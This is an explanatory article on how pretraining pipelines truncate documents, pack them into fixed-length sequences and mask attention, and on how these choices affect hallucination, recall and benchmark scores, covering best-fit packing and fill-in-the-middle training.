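# How document truncation and sequence packing in pretraining shape model behavior

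## How documents become fixed-length training sequences

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a large corpus of documents, such as web pages, books and code files. These documents range from a few words to several hundred thousand, but training software processes text in sequences of one fixed length. Engineers therefore cut long documents into parts (document truncation) and place several documents or parts in one sequence (sequence packing).

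The way documents are cut and packed into training sequences determines which earlier words are available each time a model learns to predict the next one. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, argue that cutting documents unnecessarily makes models more prone to produce statements that the text they are given does not support. In the same year, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, wrote that the influence of packing on a model's abilities was still underexplored.

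### Tokens, loss and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Beam, an open-weight model that the company Reflection presented in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has about 152,000 of them. At each position in a text the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the average loss over a text of n tokens is

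$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Perplexity, $e^{\ell}$, expresses the loss $\ell$ on another scale, and lower is better for both. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the part of a transformer that matters here is attention. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes it as a mixing step. For each position i, the model computes a weighted average

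$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a list of numbers computed at position j. The weights $a_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and each depends on how well a "query" at position i matches a "key" at position j. A mask forces chosen weights to zero. The other parts of the network treat each position separately, so attention is the only channel through which one token can affect the prediction made at another.

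The context window, written L here, is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. A training sequence is a run of up to L tokens that the model trains on as one unit. *Dataset Decomposition* (2024) points out that a sequence of l tokens yields l predictions, each based on the tokens before it, which range in number from 0 to l − 1. The model can't use text outside the sequence for any of these predictions.

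Training windows have grown, but less in the main stage of pretraining than advertised context lengths suggest. The first Llama models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and Llama 2 on 4,096. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), models still process over 95% of their pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. Very long windows come from a later stage called long-context extension, which is how Beam reaches its window of a million tokens.

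### Why the sequences have equal length

Training sequences have a fixed length because of hardware. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (Krell, Perez and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. First, compilers translate a model into fast machine code for arrays of one particular shape. For BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides, this made training about seven times faster on a standard benchmark. Second, changing the sequence length forces the system to recompile, or at least to load different code onto the chip.

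Differences in text length also leave chips waiting. Large training runs spread each step over many chips, which must all finish before they exchange results, so the chip with the longest texts holds up the rest. Krell and colleagues extrapolated from measurements on eight chips to estimate the effect on software that handles variable lengths by skipping filler. They estimated that its speed advantage would shrink to about 50% on 32 chips and 30% on 2,048, while sequences of equal length, filled with real text, would keep an advantage of about 91% at any scale.

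The simplest way to get equal lengths is to give each document its own sequence and fill the remaining space with padding tokens, which carry no training signal. Processing the padding still takes computation. Krell and colleagues counted 8.33 billion tokens in BERT's Wikipedia data at sequence length 512, of which 4.17 billion were padding, even though BERT's preparation script had already joined sentences to fill the space.

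Web text would need an even larger share of padding. RefinedWeb, a public corpus of filtered web pages, has roughly a billion documents, so putting one document in each sequence would produce at least a billion sequences. Ding and colleagues found that the same text, joined end to end, fills only 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 65 million of 8,192. With one document per sequence, at least 74% of the tokens would therefore be padding at the shorter length and about 93% at the longer one.

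Some developers still pad, but sort documents by length first. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes small models for classification and search, routes documents by estimated length into stages of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, then stores one document or chunk per row. Sorting reduces padding, but the order of the data is no longer random. Developers of general-purpose models have usually dropped the requirement that a sequence hold one document.

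### Concatenate-then-split

The method that dispenses with padding almost entirely is concatenate-then-split, which *Dataset Decomposition* calls concat-and-chunk. It goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the documents and convert each into tokens.
2. Put a special token between consecutive documents and join everything into one long stream.
3. Cut the stream every L tokens, whatever lies at the cut.
4. Train on batches of the resulting sequences.

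Ding and colleagues illustrate the result with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a window of L = 8. Call the documents A to E and leave out the special tokens for now. The stream has 31 tokens, and the cuts fall after tokens 8, 16 and 24:

```
sequence 1    A1   A2   A3   A4   A5   A6   A7   A8
sequence 2    A9   A10  A11  A12  A13  A14  B1   B2
sequence 3    B3   B4   B5   B6   B7   C1   C2   C3
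sequence 4    C4   C5   D1   D2   E1   E2   E3   --
```

Only one slot stays empty, and in a real corpus the next document would fill it. Padding each document separately, with A in two parts, would have taken six sequences and wasted 17 of 48 slots. However, this method splits three of the five documents. Document A has 14 tokens, so it had to be split to fit a window of 8. Truncating B and C was unnecessary, because another grouping of the same text into four sequences keeps both whole.

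Adding a special token after each document does not prevent documents from being split. The stream then has 36 tokens, with cuts after tokens 8, 16, 24 and 32. The last cut happens to fall between D and E, but the others still split A, B and C.

How often this happens to a short document follows from a small calculation. A document of m tokens has m − 1 gaps between neighboring tokens, and the stream has a cut at one gap in every L. If the document is equally likely to start anywhere in a sequence, and is no longer than L, the chance that a cut breaks it is

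$$\frac{m-1}{L}.$$

The average RefinedWeb document has about 530 tokens, based on the counts above. A document of that length has a 26% chance of being broken at L = 2,048 and about a 6% chance at L = 8,192. Longer windows make unnecessary cuts rarer, but a document that nearly fills the window is almost always broken at any L.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind prepared training sequences for its Gopher model. The pipeline took a crop of at most 30,720 bytes from each chosen document, joined ten crops, split the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens and discarded the short remainder. A uniformly random starting point for the crop would almost never include a document's first token, so the developers shifted the range of starting points backward by a quarter of the crop. Crops from documents of up to 7,680 bytes therefore always start at the document's beginning, while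 a crop from a 768,000-byte book has a one in a hundred chance of doing so.

The plain method is still used, especially in research that builds on older pipelines. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, follow the Pythia models' pipeline to split the Pile corpus into samples of 2,048 tokens, and study only the order of those samples during training.

### Four separate choices

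Accounts of "packing" often run together four decisions that a developer can make independently.

Pipelines differ in where they cut documents. Concatenate-then-split cuts the token stream at fixed intervals, but a pipeline can also cut only at the ends of sentences, or cut only documents longer than the sequence length L. For these longer documents, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists the options of splitting them into window-sized chunks, sliding an overlapping window along them, or dropping them. *Dataset Decomposition* cuts every document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two, so a 14-token document becomes pieces of 8, 4 and 2 tokens. Each piece forms its own sequence, and training alternates between batches of different lengths.

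Which pieces share a sequence can be chosen independently of where documents are cut. In the example above, B1 and B2 sit next to the end of A only because B came after A in the shuffle. The same pieces could instead be grouped by how well they fill a sequence, by source, or by subject.

The attention mask determines which tokens in a sequence can attend to which. In sequence 2, for example, it determines whether B1 can attend to the last six tokens of A, which come earlier in the sequence. It cannot give A9, the first token of sequence 2, access to the eight tokens that preceded it in the document, because those are in another sequence.

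The fourth choice is where to put boundary tokens. A pipeline may put an end token (EOS) after each document, a start token (BOS) before it, or both, and it may also put them at the edges of each training sequence. With EOS tokens alone, sequence 3 in the example starts at B3, and nothing marks that the document began earlier. Gopher's recipe adds BOS and EOS to each crop, but a crop can start deep inside a book, so BOS does not reliably mark the start of a document.

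When documents are simply joined into one stream, the end token (EOS) of each document is followed by the first token of an unrelated one. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) argues that this is not a meaningful continuation, and its pipeline leaves out the prediction from EOS to the next document's opening. It still uses EOS as the target for the last token of each document.

### Two masks

Models that write text from left to right must not see the token they are predicting, so every mask for them blocks later positions. The two masks in common use differ in how they treat earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues write the difference as two likelihoods. Under causal masking, the probability that the model assigns to a sequence C of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_L$ is

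$$P(C)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

so each token depends on everything before it in the sequence, including text from other documents. Under intra-document masking, a token depends only on earlier tokens of its own document. Write $s(i)$ for the position in the sequence at which the document containing token i begins. The product then becomes

$$P(C)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(x_i\mid x_{s(i)},\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

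where the first token of each document has no earlier text to go on. If a cut has broken a document, $s(i)$ is the position at which the piece in this sequence begins.

The diagrams below show a six-token sequence that holds two three-token documents, a and b. Each row is a token that attends, each column is a token it may attend to, and a 1 marks a permitted pair.

```
Causal masking                   Intra-document masking

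      a1 a2 a3 b1 b2 b3                a1 a2 a3 b1 b2 b3
a1     1  .  .  .  .  .          a1     1  .  .  .  .  .
a2     1  1  .  .  .  .          a2     1  1  .  .  .  .
a3     1  1  1  .  .  .          a3     1  1  1  .  .  .
b1     1  1  1  1  .  .          b1     .  .  .  1  .  .
b2     1  1  1  1  1  .          b2     .  .  .  1  1  .
b3     1  1  1  1  1  1          b3     .  .  .  1  1  1
```

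The rows for document a are the same in both masks. Intra-document masking removes the nine pairs in the lower left corner of the causal mask, which represent cross-document attention. This changes the likelihood factor for b1 from P(b1 | a1, a2, a3) to P(b1), and the factor for b2 from P(b2 | a1, a2, a3, b1) to P(b2 | b1).

When documents are concatenated and then split into long sequences, most of a token's context can come from other documents. *Dataset Decomposition* reports averages for RefinedWeb cut this way into sequences of 8,192 tokens. Under causal masking, the average token has 4,096 tokens of context, but only about 930 of them belong to its own document.

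The choice of mask also affects how the model can use a boundary token. Under causal masking, later tokens can attend to an EOS, which may help the model discount the text before it. Zhao and colleagues note that under intra-document masking, EOS appears only at the end of the text the model can attend to.

Developers long avoided the second mask because it seemed slow, but the slowdown depends on the implementation. Zhao and colleagues used causal masking in FlashAttention-2, a fast attention program, as their baseline. Efficiency fell by 52% when they supplied the mask as a full table in standard PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, and by 32% in a more specialized library. It fell by 4% when they had FlashAttention-2 process each document separately. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of a small Tamil-first model, describes the same method, in which the software splits each packed sample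 at its end-of-text tokens and passes each document's starting position to the attention program. In a test on one chip, the loss was about 2%.

### Early practice

The first widely used recipes packed text from different documents together, and the model had to learn to handle the boundaries. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT with several input formats. One format filled each input with up to 512 tokens of consecutive sentences, continuing into the next document when one ended, with a separator token between documents. In another, no input crossed a document boundary. Training on single-document inputs gave slightly better scores, 79.7 against 79.1 on SQuAD 2.0 and 65.6 against 64.8 on RACE, both reading comprehension tests. Liu and colleagues still used the mixed format for the rest of their work, because single-document inputs were short near the ends of documents,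 which made the batch size vary.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, also packed several texts into each batch entry, so that a batch of 128 entries of 512 tokens held about 65,000 tokens. A footnote points to the packing function in the tensor2tensor software library. Krell and colleagues later found sparsely documented code in that library that appeared to separate packed texts with a mask.

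The developers of most later models copied GPT-3's version of this procedure. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) always trained on full sequences of 2,048 tokens. For efficiency, they packed shorter documents together and used no mask between them. The model was meant to infer from an end-of-text token that the text before it was unrelated, but the appendix includes no test of whether it did.

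Cutting documents to fill fixed-length sequences is easier with left-to-right models than with BERT. Krell and colleagues explain that every token in BERT attends in both directions, so cutting a sentence short disturbs how the model processes the remaining words. In a left-to-right model, a cut doesn't affect the tokens before it, so a pipeline can cut documents at any point to fill every sequence exactly. However, the text after the cut begins a new sequence without the text that came before it.

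Krell and colleagues designed an algorithm to pack whole inputs into BERT's fixed-length sequences. It combined up to three inputs per sequence and raised the share of real tokens from 50% to 99.7%, compared with about 78% for joining inputs in order of arrival, as T5 did. They masked attention between the inputs and restarted the position numbers with each one, so a two-token input followed by a three-token input had positions 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. With both changes, packed training matched the learning curves of unpacked training in about half the time. Accuracy fell sharply without the mask.

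The mask took longer to become common in left-to-right models. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues still described causal masking across documents as standard practice and named Megatron-LM and fairseq, two widely used training frameworks, among those that followed it. By late 2026, practice varied more. Beam's developers confined attention to single documents in both pretraining and the stage that followed. *Screening Is Enough* does the same in its main training runs, but drops the mask in its controlled comparison of attention mechanisms because several of the fast attention programs being tested do not support it.

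## What is lost when a document is cut

When a document is cut, the model learns to predict the second part without seeing the first, regardless of the attention mask. How much this matters depends on what information from the first part helps predict the second, and on whether that information also appears elsewhere in the training data.

### Necessary and unnecessary truncation

Truncation is necessary only when a document is longer than the context window L. Ding and colleagues counted truncations by document length in RefinedWeb and in the Stack, a corpus of source code. Most documents in both have fewer than 2,048 tokens, and most of the truncations caused by concatenate-then-split occur in these short documents. A pipeline could therefore avoid most truncations even with a 2,048-token window.

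The chance that a cut breaks a short document of m tokens is (m − 1)/L. For a document longer than L, the same formula gives the average number of cuts. At L = 2,048, a 5,000-token document is cut 2.44 times on average, because its length makes two cuts unavoidable and it gets a third 44% of the time.

A cut matters for learning when it separates a word from the earlier words it depends on. Two tokens g positions apart have g gaps between them, so a cut separates them with probability g/L for g up to L, regardless of the document's length.

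| Distance between two tokens | Chance of separation, L = 2,048 | Chance of separation, L = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% |
| 500 | 24% | 6% |
| 1,500 | 73% | 18% |

Two tokens picked at random from a 500-token document are on average 167 tokens apart, so concatenate-then-split separates about 8% of all pairs in such documents at the shorter window and 2% at the longer one.

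Long documents lose far more. When a pipeline cuts a book into full windows, the first token of each window has no earlier text to go on and the last has L − 1 tokens. The average is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(i-1)=\frac{L-1}{2},$$

or about 1,024 tokens at L = 2,048 and 4,096 at L = 8,192. In an uncut book of 100,000 tokens, the average token would have about 50,000 tokens before it. Even the longer window leaves only 8% of that, and nothing further back than L tokens is ever in view.

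### Grounding context

Ding and colleagues use the term grounding context for the earlier text on which a later statement depends. If a cut removes that text, training still rewards the model for predicting the statement without that support. They argue that the model then becomes more likely to ignore grounding context even when a user supplies it. The result is closed-domain hallucination, meaning output that contradicts the given context or has no support in it. In their three examples, other documents could make up for the loss to different degrees.

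One is a Python file that imports a class called `DecoderModel` and loads some settings, with a cut just before the line that uses both:

```
end of one sequence      config = json.load(file)
start of the next        model = DecoderModel(**config)
```

If a cut leaves the lines that define `config` and import `DecoderModel` in the first sequence, both names are undefined in the second. A model that trains on many such fragments might use `config` in its own programs without defining it, or write `DecoderModel` when the user's code imports `EncoderModel`.

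Another copy of this file, cut at a different place, would show the names together with their definitions. The model can also learn the habit of checking which names exist from any unbroken file, so it doesn't need to remember this particular one. Even so, Ding and colleagues found that removing unnecessary cuts roughly halved the share of generated programs with undefined names. Broken examples seem unlikely to do much harm when a definition lies 100 tokens before its use, because unbroken ones outnumber them by about 19 to 1 at L = 2,048. Longer distances may explain part of the result, since imports usually stand at the top of a file. A cut separates an import from a use 1,500 tokens later nearly three times out of four.

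The second example is a news article about an earthquake at 7 a.m. on a Monday, followed by a summary that mentions "Monday morning". If the document is cut between them, the model sees the summary without the article that supports this detail. Other reports of the earthquake could teach the model to predict "Monday" from memory, but they wouldn't teach the useful lesson, which was to take the day from the article. The model can learn that only from other articles that share a sequence with their summaries.

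In the third example, a cut separates the name of a machine learning conference, ICML 2024, from its location in Vienna. Here the model loses only a fact, and other copies repair the loss. If cuts split each of a fact's n copies independently with probability q, they split all n with probability qⁿ. With q = 5%, cuts split every copy of one in 20 facts that appear once, but only one in 400 facts that appear twice. Every fact loses the same share of its copies on average, but a fact with thousands of copies still has most of them intact, while a fact with a single copy may disappear from the training data unless the pipeline reshuffles the corpus for another pass and the cut falls elsewhere.

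Ding and colleagues looked for this effect in ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part. They counted how often the subject of each question occurs together with its answer in Wikipedia. The count was below ten for 15% of Challenge questions and 9% of Easy ones. At L = 2,048, removing unnecessary cuts raised the Challenge score by 2.7 percentage points and left the Easy score almost unchanged. This fits the argument about rare facts, but the evidence is weak. The two parts differ only modestly in how rare their facts are, and at L = 8,192 the Challenge gain shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.2 points. A smaller gain would be expected at that length, though, because there are fewer cuts to remove.

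### EpiK-Eval: stories in pieces

Even if the facts in a document survive the cut, a model might learn both halves and fail to connect them. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *EpiK-Eval* with 1,800 short artificial stories, 100 for each of 18 kinds of question. In one story, Tom goes fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing again on Saturday, and the question is how many times he went fishing. Other questions are about the order of events, elapsed time, or cause and effect.

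Prato and colleagues trained two copies of each model, one on whole stories and the other on the same stories split into 6,800 separate one-sentence segments, each under the story's title and a part number such as "Part 2/3". Both copies also trained on 1,800 worked answers about other stories, to learn the format. An answer had to repeat the whole story from memory, give a line of reasoning where the task needed one, and then state the result. They counted it as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

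The models were T5, its instruction-trained variant Flan-T5, and OPT, a left-to-right model, in sizes from about 80 million to 3 billion parameters. At every size, the copy trained on segments answered far fewer questions correctly because it was worse at recalling the story. When a model repeated the story correctly, its reasoning and final answer were about as good after either kind of training.

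Among models trained on whole stories, recall improved only marginally with model size for T5 and Flan-T5, while OPT started lower and gained more. Among models trained on segments, recall improved noticeably with size, with little difference between the families, but remained well below that of models trained on whole stories.

Prato and colleagues also measured a hallucination rate, the share of recalled sentences that didn't match the story. On the training texts, it never exceeded 0.2% for any model. On the test questions, it was much higher after training on segments than after training on whole stories, and larger models had lower rates in both cases. Prato says in a blog post about the study, *EpiK-Eval and the Role of Knowledge Consolidation in Language Models*, that the errors appeared inside sentences the model had memorized flawlessly, and only when it had to rebuild a whole story.

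Prato and colleagues favor the training objective as the explanation. A model learns to connect two passages if one helps it predict the other, which can happen only if both are in the same sequence. The blog post gives the hypothetical example of a news article about a celebrity wedding planned in Miami and another, six months later, about a hurricane in Florida. Neither article helps predict the other's words, so a model could learn both and never connect them. By the same reasoning, when a document is cut, a model can remember both halves without learning the connection between them.

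It is unclear whether larger models would overcome this. Extrapolating from their recall results, Prato and colleagues estimated that a model would need 172 billion parameters to do as well on segments as an 80-million-parameter model does on whole stories. That is more than 50 times the size of the largest model they tested, and the estimate assumes that recall does not level off as models grow.

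The stories also differ from real truncated documents in ways that probably exaggerate the problem. Each segment is a single sentence, and only its title ties it to the rest of the story. The second half of a cut web page is usually much longer and often repeats the names and subjects that link it to the first half. In a real corpus, other documents may also state the connection. The training was also unusual, since 360,000 steps of 50 samples amount to about 5,000 passes over the whole-story data, or 2,100 over the segments. Scattering the pieces of real books through a pretraining corpus would be a much closer test, which Prato and colleagues suggested but lacked the computing power to run.

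### Later tests of joining facts

A follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025), replaced the stories with invented diaries. Each of up to 64,000 diarists wrote one to eight entries, and the model had to recite all of one person's entries in order. Models always did better when each diarist's entries formed a single training document than when they were scattered across several. As the number of diarists grew, this gap narrowed for all OPT models except the smallest. For Flan-T5 it barely changed in most cases, although Flan-T5 was almost perfect on merged diaries. A larger set of diarists also contained more worked examples of reciting a diary, so the OPT models may have learned from these examples how to gather scattered entries.

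In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used one-word answers to test whether models could connect two facts, which is less demanding than having them recite a text. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born. When the two facts had come from separate documents, all four models answered at chance level if they had to reply at once, but did well if they could first write out the intermediate step.

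Llama 3 8B got some immediate answers right when both facts were in the same training document, though unrelated text between the facts could lower its accuracy. Balesni and colleagues suggest that in a shared document the model can learn to predict the city directly from Russ's name, if the city comes after the name.

However, models can sometimes combine facts from separate documents. When one of the two facts was real and already familiar from pretraining, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why the model managed this but failed when both facts were invented. Their results suggest that a cut does the most harm when a model must combine two new facts without written reasoning. Models that reason in writing first can often connect the facts, as long as they remember each one.

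Both studies, like EpiK-Eval, added facts to models that had already been pretrained. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) did the same with real Wikipedia articles and found that models recalled the articles more accurately when two related ones shared a sequence. None of these experiments cut documents during pretraining.

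### Broken fill-in-the-middle examples

Left-to-right models can't normally use the text after a gap to fill it, which is a drawback for a programmer who wants code inserted in the middle of a file. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) addressed this by pretraining models from scratch on data that included rearranged documents. They split each of these documents at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and moved the middle to the end, with special tokens marking the parts. A model that reads such a document from left to right has seen both sides of the gap by the time it predicts the middle.

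This only works if the parts stay together. Suppose that a pipeline rearranges a 6,000-token document with three equal parts, and then cuts the stream every 2,048 tokens. Leaving out the special tokens, and with the document at the start of a sequence, the result is:

```
sequence 1    prefix (2,000 tokens)    suffix (48)
sequence 2    suffix (1,952)           middle (96)
sequence 3    middle (1,904)
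```

The model now predicts most of the middle without the prefix or suffix in its context. To avoid this, Bavarian and colleagues cut the stream first, then rearranged the documents or pieces of documents inside each sequence. A long document is still split into several pieces, but each rearranged piece has its own prefix, suffix and middle in the same sequence.

The experiments compared cutting before rearranging with cutting afterward, using code models of several sizes and rearranging half of the examples in each case. Models trained with cutting first were consistently better at filling gaps in programs so that the completed programs passed tests. Loss on rearranged text differed by only about 0.001 per token, so a comparison of training losses alone would have missed this benefit. The examples broken by cutting afterward did no measurable harm to ordinary left-to-right prediction.

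Bavarian and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of good examples. When cuts break some of the rearranged documents, fewer than half of the examples show the model how to fill a gap. A separate experiment supports this view, since rearranging a larger share of documents also improved gap-filling while hardly changing the loss. This mechanism is milder than the one Ding and colleagues describe, in which the model learns something wrong from broken examples. But the two orders differ in the number of both good and broken examples, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

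Later developers of code models have not settled on whether to rearrange text before or after packing it. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) rearranges whole files before packing them. *Seed-Coder* (2025) also builds its examples from original files. In *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025), Gong, Cheung and colleagues rearrange text within each packed sequence, as Bavarian and colleagues recommended, but don't compare this with the alternative. The choice matters less for short files when the context window is longer.

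A developer could also make up for broken examples by rearranging more documents, but that may harm left-to-right ability. Bavarian and colleagues saw no such harm even when they rearranged 90% of the data, but Gong and colleagues found that ordinary code generation got worse at 70% when they chose the gaps at random.

The effect of a cut probably also depends on which part it removes. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on rearranged book excerpts and later asked it to fill gaps in them. Replacing the prefix with unrelated text hurt its recall much more than replacing the suffix. In the usual order of prefix, suffix, middle, the prefix is furthest from the middle, so a cut is more likely to separate the two. *Seed-Coder* puts the suffix first, so the prefix is right next to the text the model has to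 predict.

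## Best-fit packing and the evidence that fewer cuts help

A pipeline can avoid every unnecessary cut if it chooses which pieces share a sequence instead of taking documents in the order they come. In 2024, Ding and colleagues proposed best-fit packing, a way to do this for billions of documents, and tested it by training models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### The algorithm

Best-fit packing has three steps:

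1. Split every document longer than the context window L into pieces of L tokens and a shorter last piece. Leave all other documents whole.
2. Sort the pieces from longest to shortest.
3. Take the pieces in that order and put each one in the fullest sequence that still has room for it. If no sequence has room, start a new one.

Padding fills any space left at the end.

The five documents A to E from the earlier example have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, and the window is L = 8. Only A is longer than the window, so best-fit packing splits it into pieces of 8 and 6 tokens. Sorted from longest to shortest, the pieces now have 8, 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2 tokens.

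```
piece         goes into            room left in each sequence
8  (A1-A8)    sequence 1, new      0
7  (B)        sequence 2, new      0   1
6  (A9-A14)   sequence 3, new      0   1   2
5  (C)        sequence 4, new      0   1   2   3
3  (E)        sequence 4           0   1   2   0
2  (D)        sequence 3           0   1   0   0
```

The finished sequences look like this:

```
sequence 1    A1   A2   A3   A4   A5   A6   A7   A8
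sequence 2    B1   B2   B3   B4   B5   B6   B7   --
sequence 3    A9   A10  A11  A12  A13  A14  D1   D2
sequence 4    C1   C2   C3   C4   C5   E1   E2   E3
```

Concatenate-then-split also produced four sequences with one empty slot, but it cut A, B and C. Best-fit packing cuts only A, which is too long to fit in one sequence.

Sequences 3 and 4 still combine unrelated documents, so a developer who uses best-fit packing must still choose a mask.

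### Speed and wasted space

Finding the grouping that needs the fewest sequences is a version of the bin packing problem, for which no one knows an exact method that is fast in every case. Best-fit packing gives an approximate answer. For large inputs, it is only guaranteed to need at most 11/9 as many sequences as the best possible grouping, or about 22% more.

Real corpora need far less padding, because they contain many short documents that fill the gaps beside long ones. For RefinedWeb at L = 2,048, Ding and colleagues found that best-fit packing needed 6,253 more sequences than the 260 million from concatenate-then-split. This increase of 0.0024% is about one padding token for every 20 sequences. The increase was 0.0006% for RefinedWeb at L = 8,192 and 0.0028% for the Stack at L = 2,048.

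Speed is the harder problem, because a program with a billion pieces to place can't look through every open sequence each time. But sequences with the same amount of room are interchangeable, so it only needs to track which of the at most L amounts of room are available. It does this with a binary tree that has one leaf for each amount from 1 to L. A leaf holds its own number if some sequence has exactly that much room, and zero otherwise. Each node higher up holds the larger of the two values below it.

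This is the tree in the example just before the program places the three-token document E. The last leaf, with 8, represents a new, empty sequence.

```
                        8
            3                       8
      2           3           0           8
   1     2     3     0     0     0     0     8
```

The program starts at the top of the tree and looks for the smallest amount of room that is at least 3. At each node it goes left if the left value is large enough, and right otherwise. Here it goes left to the 3, then right because the left value is only 2, then left to the leaf for 3. A separate table lists the sequences with that much room. The program adds E to one of them, sequence 4, and updates the tree.

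Each search takes about log₂ L comparisons, or 11 for a window of 2,048 tokens, so placing N pieces takes O(N log L) time. A tree of all the open sequences would need O(N log N) time, or about 30 comparisons per piece for a billion pieces. A Python version of best-fit packing grouped a billion documents in three hours on a single processor thread. First-fit packing, which puts each piece in the earliest sequence with room, took more than seven hours. The order of sequences matters in first-fit packing, so it can't treat equally full ones as interchangeable.

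### Scores with and without unnecessary cuts

Ding and colleagues pretrained three pairs of models with the Llama architecture. In each pair, one model trained on sequences from concatenate-then-split and the other on sequences from best-fit packing. Two pairs were text models with 13 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, one pair with a window of 2,048 tokens and the other with a window of 8,192. The third pair were code models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens with a window of 2,048.

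The following results are for the shorter window. All the differences are statistically significant except possibly the last, an average for which the paper reports no significance test.

| Test | Concatenate-then-split | Best-fit packing | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: exact answers from a passage | 53.9% | 61.6% | +14% |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 21.5% | 24.4% | +14% |
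| NarrativeQA: questions about stories | 60.4% | 63.9% | +6% |
| RTE: whether one text implies another | 55.7% | 60.3% | +8% |
| NQ-Swap: passages with altered facts | 45.6% | 51.0% | +12% |
| MemoTrap: instructions that conflict with familiar text | 35.6% | 41.6% | +17% |
| HumanEval: programs with undefined names (lower is better) | 5.1% | 2.4% | −53% |
| MBPP: programs with undefined names (lower is better) | 9.5% | 4.0% | −58% |
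| Six commonsense and knowledge tests, average | 64.4% | 64.8% | +0.7% |

NQ-Swap and MemoTrap test most directly whether a model uses the text it is given. NQ-Swap replaces the correct answer in a passage with a different name, and the model has to give the new name even if it has memorized the old one. In MemoTrap, the model has to write something other than the wording it is likely to have memorized. MemoTrap showed the largest relative gain of the text accuracy tests, but the better model still got more than half of the MemoTrap items wrong.

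Relative gains can also understate a difference. RTE has two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50%. The packed model scored 10.3 points above that and the other model 5.7, a larger difference than the relative gain of "+8%" suggests.

The measure of undefined names is unusually reliable because a program checks the generated code for names that are used but never defined, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's judgment. The packed model also wrote more programs that passed their tests, though the gain was small with one attempt per problem: 18.3% against 17.5% on HumanEval, and 23.5% against 22.6% on MBPP. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 40.6% of HumanEval problems at least once, against 35.3%.

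On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, best-fit packing improved both overlap with the reference summaries and automatic measures of faithfulness to the article. The prompt asked for three sentences, and at the shorter context window the model trained with best-fit packing wrote 3.1 on average, compared with 4.9 for the model trained without it. This may be because a model can learn how a text's opening determines where it should stop only from sequences that contain both the opening and the end. Extra sentences lower the overlap score, so part of the improvement in overlap may come from the shorter summaries.

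Many other differences were not significant. At the shorter window, best-fit packing made no significant difference on five of the eight reading comprehension tests: QuAC, Natural Questions, BoolQ and both parts of RACE. Ding and colleagues suggest that models can answer many items in Natural Questions from memory, and that choosing from a fixed list of answers, as in RACE, leaves less room for hallucination. Only three of the 12 comparisons on commonsense and knowledge tests were significant. On XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, best-fit packing made no significant difference at the shorter window. At the longer window, it improved overlap with the reference summaries but not measured faithfulness.

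No test showed a significant loss from best-fit packing. However, the comparison used only one model per method in each setting. A significance test can show that two trained models differ, but not how much the scores would change after retraining with the same method from a different random start.

### Fewer cuts or a different mask?

The two models in each pair also differed in their attention masks, with causal masking for the concatenate-then-split model and intra-document masking for the packed model. A better score for the packed model could therefore come from fewer cuts, from masking out unrelated text, or from both.

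To separate the two, Ding and colleagues trained another 13-billion-parameter text model on concatenate-then-split sequences with intra-document masking, at the 2,048-token window.

| Average score | Concatenate-then-split, causal mask | Concatenate-then-split, intra-document mask | Best-fit packing, intra-document mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 46.7 | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| Natural language inference | 49.3 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
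| Context following | 40.6 | 42.4 | 46.3 |
| Summarization | 12.2 | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| Commonsense and knowledge | 64.4 | 64.8 | 64.8 |

In the last two columns, each token can attend only to tokens in its own document, so which documents share a sequence can't affect a token's context. The main remaining difference between these models is where their training documents were cut.

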